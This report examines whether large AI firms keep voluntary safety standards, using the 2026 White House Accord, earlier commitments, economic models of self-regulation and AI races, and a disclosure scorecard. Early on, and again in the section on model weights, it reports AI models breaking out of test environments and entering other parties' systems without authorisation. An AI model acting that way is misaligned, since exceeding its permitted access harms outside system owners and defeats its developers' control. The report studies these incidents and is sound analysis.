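# Do the largest AI firms keep safety standards that carry no penalty?

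## What the firms have signed and who checks it

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement on AI safety that President Donald Trump and leaders of six American technology firms signed on 29 September 2026. The firms are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and the other five build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. "Super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a technical term, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

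The accord is the newest of several voluntary standards in the industry, meaning practices that firms choose to adopt and no law requires. Since 2023 the largest developers have made such promises to two American administrations, to the governments that met at a summit in Seoul, and to the public in their own policy documents. None of these promises carries a penalty under its terms, such as a fine, expulsion or a blocked release. How far do firms keep their word when nobody can punish them for breaking it, and what difference does it make that these firms dominate their market?

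### The text of the 2026 accord

The accord fills one page, with a second for the signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's signatory was its president, Greg Brockman. The core of the accord is a list of four "layers of controls and audits", which the conservative outlet The Western Journal (2026) quoted at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

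Each firm is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees this work, receives everyone's reports and must make sure the problems are fixed.

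The line about hacking follows recent incidents in testing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, before the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other parties' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the firm decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a firm whose controls are weak but work as designed. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a similar complaint to the BBC, saying that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". MercoPress (2026) relayed her remark in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, along with a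 warning from Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne that self-regulation could mean "only minimal safeguards".

The promise is stronger in some parts of the page than in others. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points to the word "should" in the passage that introduces the four layers. Near the end, the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not any law requires it. A lawyer for one of the firms would cite "should" to argue that the promise isn't binding, while a critic would cite "committed" to hold the firm to it. The wording mattered little for signatories such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which, as Eastland notes, had already promised to work with independent evaluators.

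The accord sets no consequences for a breach, MercoPress reported. According to *US AI accord* in Business Standard, it also provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so two firms could both pass an audit without having faced the same test. None of the accord's four layers obliges a firm to publish its auditor's findings, which go to the board committee. A firm could therefore receive a damning report, fix the fault and keep the matter private without breaching the accord.

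Trump told reporters that he considered the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the signing brought no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses.

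Defenders of the accord present it as a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A less generous reading is pre-emption, meaning that the firms adopted a voluntary standard to forestall or shape a binding law. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. The wording fits both readings, and a firm could sincerely have both aims.

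### The dates set in December

The accord had no timetable when it was signed. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter later that month, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Task force members met representatives of the signatories on 3 December, and the meeting produced deadlines for the accord, which Semafor still called "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

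The White House's statement on that meeting, quoted by CNA (2026), uses three different verbs for what the firms will do. The firms *agreed* that by 31 December 2026 each would have its internal team in place and an outside auditor under contract. They also agreed to announce a process for implementing internal controls by that date, so only a plan for the controls is due by then. They *committed* to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is weaker. Each firm "will aim" to have one meet by 31 January "to review its compliance with the Accord", so a firm whose committee never meets would not break a promise.

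It is also odd that the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, since a firm may have an auditor in place in early January with no agreed minimum to audit against. The word "internal" in "minimum internal standards" suggests that each firm will write its own, though it is unclear from the statement whether the six will share one text. A committee of each firm's own board is to review that firm's compliance.

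Still, a date is worth something. Before December nobody could have said that a signatory was late. From 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be telling, if not conclusive. (The December statement lists SpaceX where most of the September reports had xAI; Musk runs both.)

### Earlier promises and the firms' own frameworks

The Biden administration had taken a similar approach three years earlier. In July 2023 it obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. In July 2024 the White House (2024) announced that Apple had joined, bringing the total to sixteen companies, which do not include xAI.

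The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and with one another, guard their model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to build AI that helps with society's greatest problems. For an outsider, deciding what would count as breaking that final commitment is much harder than checking whether a company has published a report.

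The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen firms signed at the time, including xAI and developers from Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China; Nvidia joined later. Their central promise was more demanding than anything in the 2023 list. Each firm agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them. Each also agreed to publish all this as a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

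A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which work in broadly the same way. The firm picks a risk, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the level of ability at which it would start to worry. It tests each new model for that ability. If the model reaches that level, the firm adds safeguards it has described in advance, or holds the model back until it has them. The firm sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results, and it can amend the document later. Outside review was still at the design stage in 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists, among the research centre's projects,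 frameworks that independent parties could use to assess whether frontier companies keep to their commitments.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to let the government test their most powerful models (Axios, 2026, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). In June, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered a wider voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Unlike in the arrangements above, the administration sets the terms and federal officials do the checking, though a firm may still decline to take part.

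| Instrument | Who wrote the text | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House, in talks with the firms | Each firm checks itself | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The host governments, in talks with the firms | Each firm, through the framework it publishes | Nobody |
| A firm's safety framework | The firm | The firm, with outside testers if it invites them | Nobody outside the firm |
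| White House Accord, 2026 | The White House and the firms; the drafter is unclear | An internal team, an auditor the firm hires and a board committee | Nobody |
| Government model reviews, 2026 | The US administration | Federal officials | Nobody, if a firm stays out |

The last column covers only the instruments themselves. Laws in the European Union and some American states cover some of the same conduct and carry penalties.

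"Voluntary" and "industry-written" mean different things in this table. A standard is voluntary if no law obliges the firm to take part, which is true of every row. It is industry-written if the firms it covers, or a body they fund, drafted its text. The safety frameworks clearly meet that definition, while the government reviews clearly don't. The accord is hard to classify because Duball describes a pact "forged between CEOs and U.S. President Donald Trump", which leaves open who drafted it. But the signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and whatever they produce at those meetings will be industry-written.

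A firm self-certifies when it declares that it meets a standard and needs no outside check before doing so. Binding law can allow this. In the European Union, a manufacturer of ordinary electrical goods must meet legal safety requirements, but in most cases it may declare its own conformity. The accord is partly self-certified. It provides for an external auditor, which the 2023 commitments did not do for compliance as a whole, but it does not stop a signatory from claiming compliance before the auditor has finished or after the auditor has disagreed.

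### The signatories' place in the market

Zuckerberg wrote after the signing that "the leaders of every major American lab" had committed to the controls. He is an interested party, but his claim is close to accurate. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing set out a path to more than $2 trillion. These valuations reflect investors' hopes rather than market share, so they are better evidence of expected dominance than of present dominance. Google and Meta can add a new model to products that much of the world already uses.

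Unlike the other signatories, Nvidia is mainly a hardware company. It sells them processors for training and running their models, although Google relies heavily on chips of its own design. The four layers are for firms "training and deploying frontier models", so they fit Nvidia rather awkwardly. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the other signatories' growth. It could in principle refuse chips to a developer that broke its commitments, but the accord gives it no such role.

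Some large firms did not sign the accord. Eastland says nearly two dozen technology executives attended the White House lunch. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported in *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* that the guests included Jeff Bezos of Amazon and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir. None of these three firms signed, though Amazon and Microsoft had both signed the 2023 commitments. No developer from outside the United States signed either, whereas the Seoul list included several.

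Dominant firms can also get privileged access to officials' explanations of the rules. In August 2026 the administration told a handful of firms that it would not publish its framework for the voluntary government reviews. Semafor (2026) reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that people in the industry worried that firms outside the briefing might not opt in because they would not know enough about the framework. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a few companies had attended a discussion of it, and Fortune described a fear among smaller and open-source developers that such arrangements could entrench the leaders. This is only a fear so far, but it does show that a standard can create difficulties for everyone else without burdening the largest signatories.

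### Four things "compliance" can mean

A claim that a firm "complies" with one of these standards may mean that it has signed, that it has published evidence of doing what the standard requires, that it actually does it, or that the harm in question has become less likely. Some of these can be true while others are false, as the commitment to protect model weights, which appears in both the 2023 and 2024 texts, illustrates.

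Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, but the resulting weights are a set of numbers that fits on a few storage drives. Anyone who steals a copy has the model without paying to train it, and can strip out its safeguards. Firms therefore promised, in nearly the same words in 2023 and 2024, to "invest in" cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Signing is the easiest test to pass, and all six signatories of the accord had signed at least one version of this promise. The promise is also easy to keep. Any substantial spending on security counts as investment, and a firm that publishes its weights for anyone to download does not break the promise, because it covers only unreleased weights.

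Evidence of compliance is harder to find. A firm can describe its security measures in its safety framework or in the report that accompanies a new model, and outside researchers can score the description. The score measures *documented* compliance, which is public evidence that a firm does what the standard requires and may differ from what the firm actually does. For the security of model weights, the score can be too low or too high. A detailed account of the defences would help someone trying to steal the weights, and the Seoul text excuses firms from disclosures that would increase risk. A careful firm may therefore publish little and score badly, while a careless one can score well by publishing an impressive policy.

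Conduct here means who can actually reach the file. The 2023 text includes limiting access to staff whose jobs require it and running a programme to detect insider threats. Checking whether a firm does this requires reading the access logs and perhaps trying to get in, so the checker has to be an employee, an auditor with real access, or a court. If the policy restricts access to fifty people and the logs show five hundred, sociologists of organisations would call this *decoupling*, which means that a firm adopts a policy on paper without changing its daily practice. The term also covers a less obvious failure, in which practice changes as promised but doesn't produce the result the policy was meant to bring.

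The fourth meaning covers that less obvious failure, and weights are again the example. A firm might limit access to fifty people, catch every dishonest employee, and still lose the weights to a foreign intelligence service that its defences weren't built to stop. It might not notice, so the absence of a known theft proves little. A rival could also train its own model on the answers the original gives to paying customers, without taking the weights. Weights are a developer's most valuable trade secret, and any sensible firm would guard them against competitors even if it had signed nothing. Good security at a signatory is therefore weak evidence that signing changed anything. Protection beyond what the firm's own commercial interest requires would be better evidence.

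Perfectly guarded weights would not have prevented the incidents that preceded the accord, either. In Anthropic's cases, the models reached outside systems from the company's own test environments, so no one had to steal the weights. The accord addresses this danger directly in its line about models that hack. But the December and January milestones require the firms only to form a team, hire an auditor, announce a process and adopt standards, with a board meeting to follow if they do. A firm could meet every deadline while its models got into other people's systems as often as before.

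## Models of why a firm would keep a promise without a penalty

Guarding model weights serves a developer's own interest, but a developer that keeps a promise to hold back a finished model until it passes a safety test loses revenue and perhaps its lead. Economists have suggested three reasons why a firm might keep such a promise when nobody can fine it: its own reputation, the reputation it shares with its industry, and the hope of preventing a law.

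### Reputation and the threat of law

If a bank pays for a model partly because the developer promised to test it, the developer may lose the contract over news that it skipped the tests. Staff may also leave, and investors may ask for better terms. All this depends on the news getting out and on customers caring about it more than about price and quality.

Firms share a reputation when outsiders can't or don't tell them apart. A serious accident at one AI developer could turn the public against all developers, including the careful ones. Each firm therefore benefits from its rivals' caution as well as its own.

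The third motive is pre-emption, in which firms avoid a law by voluntarily doing part of what it would require. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this formally in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, consumers have to organise and lobby to get a law passed, which is costly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth $10 million to consumers and lobbying for it would cost them $4 million, so they would lobby. If firms voluntarily provide $7 million of the benefit, the law would add only $3 million, which is less than lobbying would cost, and consumers will not lobby.

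Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms responded by cutting their releases. The measure is rough, because a growing conservation group may also mean more local customers who dislike pollution.

Pre-emption works only while a law looks possible, and a voluntary agreement doesn't show that a law is possible. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) modelled schemes in which a government offers firms good publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation. Lyon showed that they may instead be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has ruled out a tax. The 2026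 accord could be either kind.

Innes and Sam (2008) list more motives from earlier research, including avoiding liability, boycotts and inspections. A firm may also adopt a strict standard hoping that the government will impose it on everyone, because the cost would hurt its rivals more. A dominant firm might therefore keep a demanding promise for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### Free riding, adverse selection and clubs

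Potoski and Prakash (2003) treat a voluntary programme as a club whose main benefit is its good name. Members can share the name without using it up, and the club can in principle deny it to outsiders. A firm could take the same precautions alone, but by joining it also gets credit from people who trust the club and have never examined the firm.

A standard that earns its members a good reputation also attracts free riders, which enjoy the reputation without keeping the standard. If outsiders can't see who complies, free riders look the same as careful members and spend less, so careful members have less and less reason to keep complying.

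Adverse selection happens earlier, when firms decide whether to join. A firm with a poor record has the most to gain from the reputation that membership brings, while a firm that everyone already trusts gains little. If nobody checks, joining also requires almost nothing of the firm with the poor record. The members may then be worse than the industry as a whole, a possibility researchers have examined in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. This is probably a smaller problem for the accord than free riding. Nearly every leading American developer signed, so customers can learn very little from membership about how one developer differs from another.

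Club theorists propose monitoring members and punishing those that cheat. *Regulation by Reputation*, a study of clubs that charities join to show they are well run, notes that clubs add monitoring and sanctions because outsiders cannot fully observe whether members comply, but that these measures make membership more expensive. A strict club may struggle to recruit, while a lax one may recruit everybody, so that membership no longer distinguishes those that are well run.

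*Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) adds the problem of crowding. Membership in a club distinguishes a firm less as more firms join, yet the public gains when more firms take precautions. The paper compares clubs run by governments, industry and environmental groups. If monitoring is perfect and the benefit to the public is low enough, a government that cannot control a club's size may prefer to let industry run it. Frontier AI doesn't meet those conditions, because outsiders see little of what developers do and the developers themselves say that the public has a great deal at stake.

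### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Keeping a promise costs a firm c. If the firm breaks the promise, there is a chance d that the breach becomes known. The firm then loses h through its own reputation, and the industry as a whole loses H, because customers grow wary of every developer or a government passes a costly law. The firm bears a part of that industry-wide loss equal to its share of the industry, s. If it cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

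c < d(h + sH)

Let h be $100 million and H $2 billion.

| Firm | Share (s) | Cost of keeping the promise (c) | Chance of discovery (d) | Expected loss from a breach | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 5% | $200m | 0.3 | $60m | Breaks it |
| Large firm | 40% | $200m | 0.3 | $270m | Keeps it |
| Large firm in a race | 40% | $500m | 0.3 | $270m | Breaks it |
| Large firm in a race, under closer watch | 40% | $500m | 0.6 | $540m | Keeps it |

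The small firm and the large firm face the same cost and the same chance of discovery. They behave differently because the large one would bear $800 million of the industry's loss and the small one only $100 million. At these values, a firm keeps the promise only if it has at least about 28% of the industry.

In a race, a delay could make the firm lose its lead, so c rises to $500 million and even the large firm does better by cheating. Shared reputation alone would then make it keep its promise only if it had at least 78% of the industry. Doubling the chance of discovery would make keeping the promise the better choice again, without any fine.

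The inequality leaves out several factors. A scandal at one developer might benefit a rival by sending it customers. A firm also has less to lose from disgracing the industry if it expects a competitor to do so anyway. And because a firm decides what to publish, it partly controls the chance that a broken promise will be discovered.

### Why size can also weaken a standard

So far the example favours a concentrated industry, because a firm with a large share has more to protect. But suppose the members of a standard could expel a firm, which would cost it $500 million. The small firm's expected loss from a breach would rise from $60 million to $210 million, so it would keep a promise that costs $200 million. The large firm in a race would still cheat, because its expected loss of $420 million would be less than the $500 million cost of keeping the promise.

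The largest member would probably never be expelled in any case. Expelling it would leave the standard covering much less of the market, and the remaining firms would have to keep costly rules while competing with a rival that doesn't. They therefore have a strong reason to overlook a breach, and the largest member can work this out in advance.

Large firms can also change c, the cost of keeping the promise, by influencing how it is worded. If a promise not to release a dangerous model becomes a promise to review it before release, the cost may fall from $500 million to $5 million. Every signatory will then comply without making the public any safer.

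*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares governance arrangements. It notes that frontier laboratories design and revise their own commitments, and that when one weakens its standards, the others face market pressure to follow. The paper rates these commitments "failing" on four of six dimensions and "strained" on the other two. The ratings are judgements, and the paper's description fits the firms' own safety frameworks better than it fits the White House's 2023 text.

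### When members control the enforcement

An industry can go further and set up a self-regulatory organisation, which it funds and partly runs, and which makes rules for its members and can discipline them. American stockbrokers have had such bodies, and nuclear plant operators have one. How strict would such a body choose to be?

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how a self-regulatory body enforces rules against fraud. In the model, the body first decides how likely it is to investigate a member and what penalties to impose. The members then deal with customers under that policy. Because the body serves its members, it enforces the rules less strictly than customers would like.

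When an industry body enforces its rules laxly, even its honest members can profit. If the body rarely investigates, customers have to pay members more to make honesty worth their while. In an ordinary market, a competitor would win those customers by offering stricter checks at a lower price, but here the body sets the checks for every member. Firms that otherwise compete so gain something like a monopolist's power over price.

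The threat of government oversight can offset most of this market power, even when officials investigate less efficiently than the industry's own body. Members would rather police themselves, so they enforce more strictly to keep officials out. This is another form of pre-emption, through enforcement rather than the rules. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports an experiment whose results matched these predictions.

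The accord has neither the common investigating body nor the government backstop that DeMarzo and colleagues assume. The fraud model may also overstate how well self-regulation would work in AI, because a cheated investor is a customer who can refuse to pay as much next time, while many of the people an AI accident could hurt have no contract with the developer.

*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), a later paper by the same economists, showed that investigations can displace reputation. Customers who rely on reputation may desert an agent after a bad result, whether or not anyone has proved fraud, but an investigator penalises only those it finds guilty. Agents may therefore prefer investigations by their own self-regulatory body, and the threat of such investigations can leave agents better off and their customers worse off. A signatory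 of the accord could use its auditor in this way, by asking critics to wait for a report that it has no duty to publish.

### What a race adds

In the worked example, a race was simply a higher cost. Models of AI races are meant to explain where that cost comes from and whether a firm would still keep its promise.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned rather than causing a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from zero, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

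Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. If there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at one. If μ and e are both one, two teams will choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams will choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk. If the two teams' enmity, e, falls by half, they will choose full safety.

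Fewer competitors are usually safer in this model, and the paper recommends encouraging teams to merge. More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same parameter values, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability, and stays at 67% when both know everything. A leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. But the teams in the model make no promises, and they race only once, so none could retaliate against a team that cheated.

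*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes promises in its model. Pairs of developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Safe development costs money, while unsafe development is free and, in the main runs, 1.5 times as fast, but risks losing everything. The simulated population has 100 players, who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

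At that speed, unsafe development is best for the players as a group if the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, they choose safety on their own. Between those levels, safety would be better for the group, but players end up choosing unsafe development. Han and colleagues then let each pair agree in advance to be safe. Agreeing is voluntary, but the partner or an outside institution may slow down a player who agrees and then cheats. With this option, unsafe play became rarer in the middle range, and players could still take risks where the risk of disaster was low.

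The title could mislead readers thinking of the White House Accord, because in this model only joining is voluntary and a breach carries a penalty. When punishing a cheater slowed the punisher as much as the cheater, some players joined and cheated anyway. Others kept their own promises but left the punishment to someone else, as members of a standard might leave it to their largest firm. The 33% figure also depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Counting harm to the public would shrink the range in which recklessness is worth the risk.

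*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game in which two safe companies earn 1.0 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2.0 each. A company that plays unsafe against a safe rival earns 2.4 and leaves the rival 0.6. Unsafe development therefore earns more in every round, whatever the other company does. The only reason to choose safety is a risk that builds up over the whole race, so a manager who looks one quarter ahead would never choose it.

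### Two models from 2026

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 differ on whether firms could slow down together without enforcement.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a race model to the accord itself. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, just as the firm in the worked example counted only its share of the industry's loss.

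In Gan's baseline, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%, though it would have to overcome the objection that it amounts to a cartel. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

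A voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. If only one lab kept the pledge, its rivals would reduce research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. Having fewer labs helps here too, since the probability is 53% with only two racing labs.

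These percentages are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the value of a head start so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Each lab in the model also chooses one speed and sticks to it, so no lab can threaten to speed up if another cheats.

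*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) centers on that threat. In its model, two firms can change their development speed at any moment, and each sees how capable the other is. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate g, and the firms' top speed is set to one. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

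The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which the paper expresses as a single rate of disaster. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and a permanent race is not. Between these limits, either a safe pace or a permanent race can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

In the middle range, each firm may hold back because it expects the other to race forever if it doesn't. That expectation deters racing as a penalty would, without a regulator or a contract. But mutual racing is also stable, since a firm that slows down while its rival races only loses its lead. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that breaks its promise can hide new capabilities until release and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, a safe pace survives only if the rival can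 react quickly.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes a race more dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it makes restraint easier. The results are compatible because teams in the earlier model can use what they learn only to decide how much risk to take, while firms in the later one can also use it to detect cheating and respond. For a real standard, this supports disclosing whether firms comply and, less clearly, how close each is to the next breakthrough. But the later model has only two firms, both aware of the danger. Six signatories that differ in their views of the risk and face competitors outside the agreement would find it harder to keep one another in check.

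### Predictions that the evidence can test

If these models are roughly right, firms will keep their promises only when doing so does little harm to their business. They will publish frameworks and hire auditors but seldom delay an important product, and they will break promises most often around the time of rivals' releases. A firm that held back a valuable model while a competitor gained an advantage would be evidence against this prediction, unless the firm had a commercial reason to wait.

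Compliance should also be better where outsiders can see it, so the same firm may publish a report as promised but neglect its promise to restrict access to a file. In programmes with no monitoring or sanctions, members should perform no better than similar firms that never joined, and worse where adverse selection is strong.

The threat of legislation should influence firms even when no law follows. Voluntary effort should therefore rise and fall with the likelihood of legislation, and industry bodies backed by a regulator should discipline their members more strictly than those without one.

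The models differ on how a firm's size affects whether it keeps its promises. If shared reputation is the stronger force, the largest firms will keep a given promise more often than small ones, but if bargaining power is stronger, they will break promises without consequence or get the text weakened so that they don't need to break it. Counting kept promises cannot show which force is stronger, because a firm that has weakened a promise can easily keep it. A better test is how the other members respond when the largest one is caught in a serious breach.

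## Scorecards built from what AI firms publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of AI firms' promises with what the firms publish. It scores the sixteen companies that had signed the Biden administration's commitments by July 2024. A firm earns a point for each part of a promise that its public documents show it keeps, and nothing for a part it keeps without publishing evidence.

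### How the White House scorecard works

The White House's eight commitments are loosely worded. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators gives 480 scores.

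The team used only documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, such as policies, technical reports and blog posts, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two members independently scored every company on every indicator, justifying each score with a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest in discussion.

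Wang and colleagues describe this as substantial agreement, which is a little generous. The companies earned roughly half of the available points, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The 117 disagreements also average about seven per company. The one-point gap between OpenAI (25) and Anthropic (24) therefore means little, though a ten-point gap is harder to dismiss.

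OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each had 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The mean is 53.3% in the preprint and 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Both abstracts give an average of 17% for this commitment, but the preprint's results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir. The preprint's text lists it among eleven companies with no points for weight security, but the table of scores gives it all three. The companies have 11 of a possible 48 points (22.9%) if Palantir's three are counted, and 8 (17%) if they aren't.

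The next-lowest score, 34.4% in the preprint, was for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. This is the more worrying of the two results. A firm has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, but a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it, so a firm that doesn't advertise one most likely doesn't have one.

Every company reported what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since listing capabilities also advertises the models. This fits the prediction that firms keep promises that suit their business. But no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, though a rich firm could do this cheaply. Cost therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the vagueness of that promise may matter as much.

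### How the scoring rules move the results

The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images scored highest, at 92.2%. Half of the sixteen companies made no models that produce either, and Wang and colleagues gave them the points by default. Anthropic therefore received all four points for a commitment that did not apply to it.

Without those points, Anthropic would have 20 out of 26, and its score would fall only from 80% to 77%. A hypothetical firm with 11 points out of 30, four of them awarded by default, would fall from 37% to 27% (7 out of 26). The rule helps weak firms most because the default points make up more of their total.

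Counting all 30 indicators equally also gives some commitments more weight than others. Public reporting has seven indicators and outside reporting of flaws has two, so a firm gains more from writing full reports than from paying people to find its mistakes. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the mean score would fall from 53% to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google.

When a firm's conduct was contradictory, the team gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Elsewhere the team was stricter than the firms, eight of which had published their own accounts of how they met the commitments. Meta claimed that it shared information by publishing documents about its models, but the team required it to share something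 that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, but didn't say whether it covered its AI systems.

Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* did an earlier check in 2024 that gave the firms more chance to answer. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. The two checks agree, which is mildly reassuring, though both relied on what companies chose to disclose.

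### Why the leading developers score higher

The result most relevant to dominant firms is that members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than other companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies averaged 74.4% on Wang and colleagues' scorecard, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. The lowest-scoring members were 13 percentage points above IBM, the highest-scoring non-member.

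The scores track leadership in AI more closely than company size. The six high scorers all develop general-purpose models near the frontier and sell products built on them. Apple, one of the most valuable companies in the world, came last, and Nvidia scored only 50%. Anthropic, one of the high scorers, was a young start-up by comparison.

Grouping Wang and colleagues' individual scores by commitment shows where the leaders are ahead.

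| Commitment | Six Forum members | Other ten signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reporting of flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% |
| Sharing information | 83% | 35% |
| Security of model weights | 44% | 10% (0% without Palantir's disputed points) |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% |
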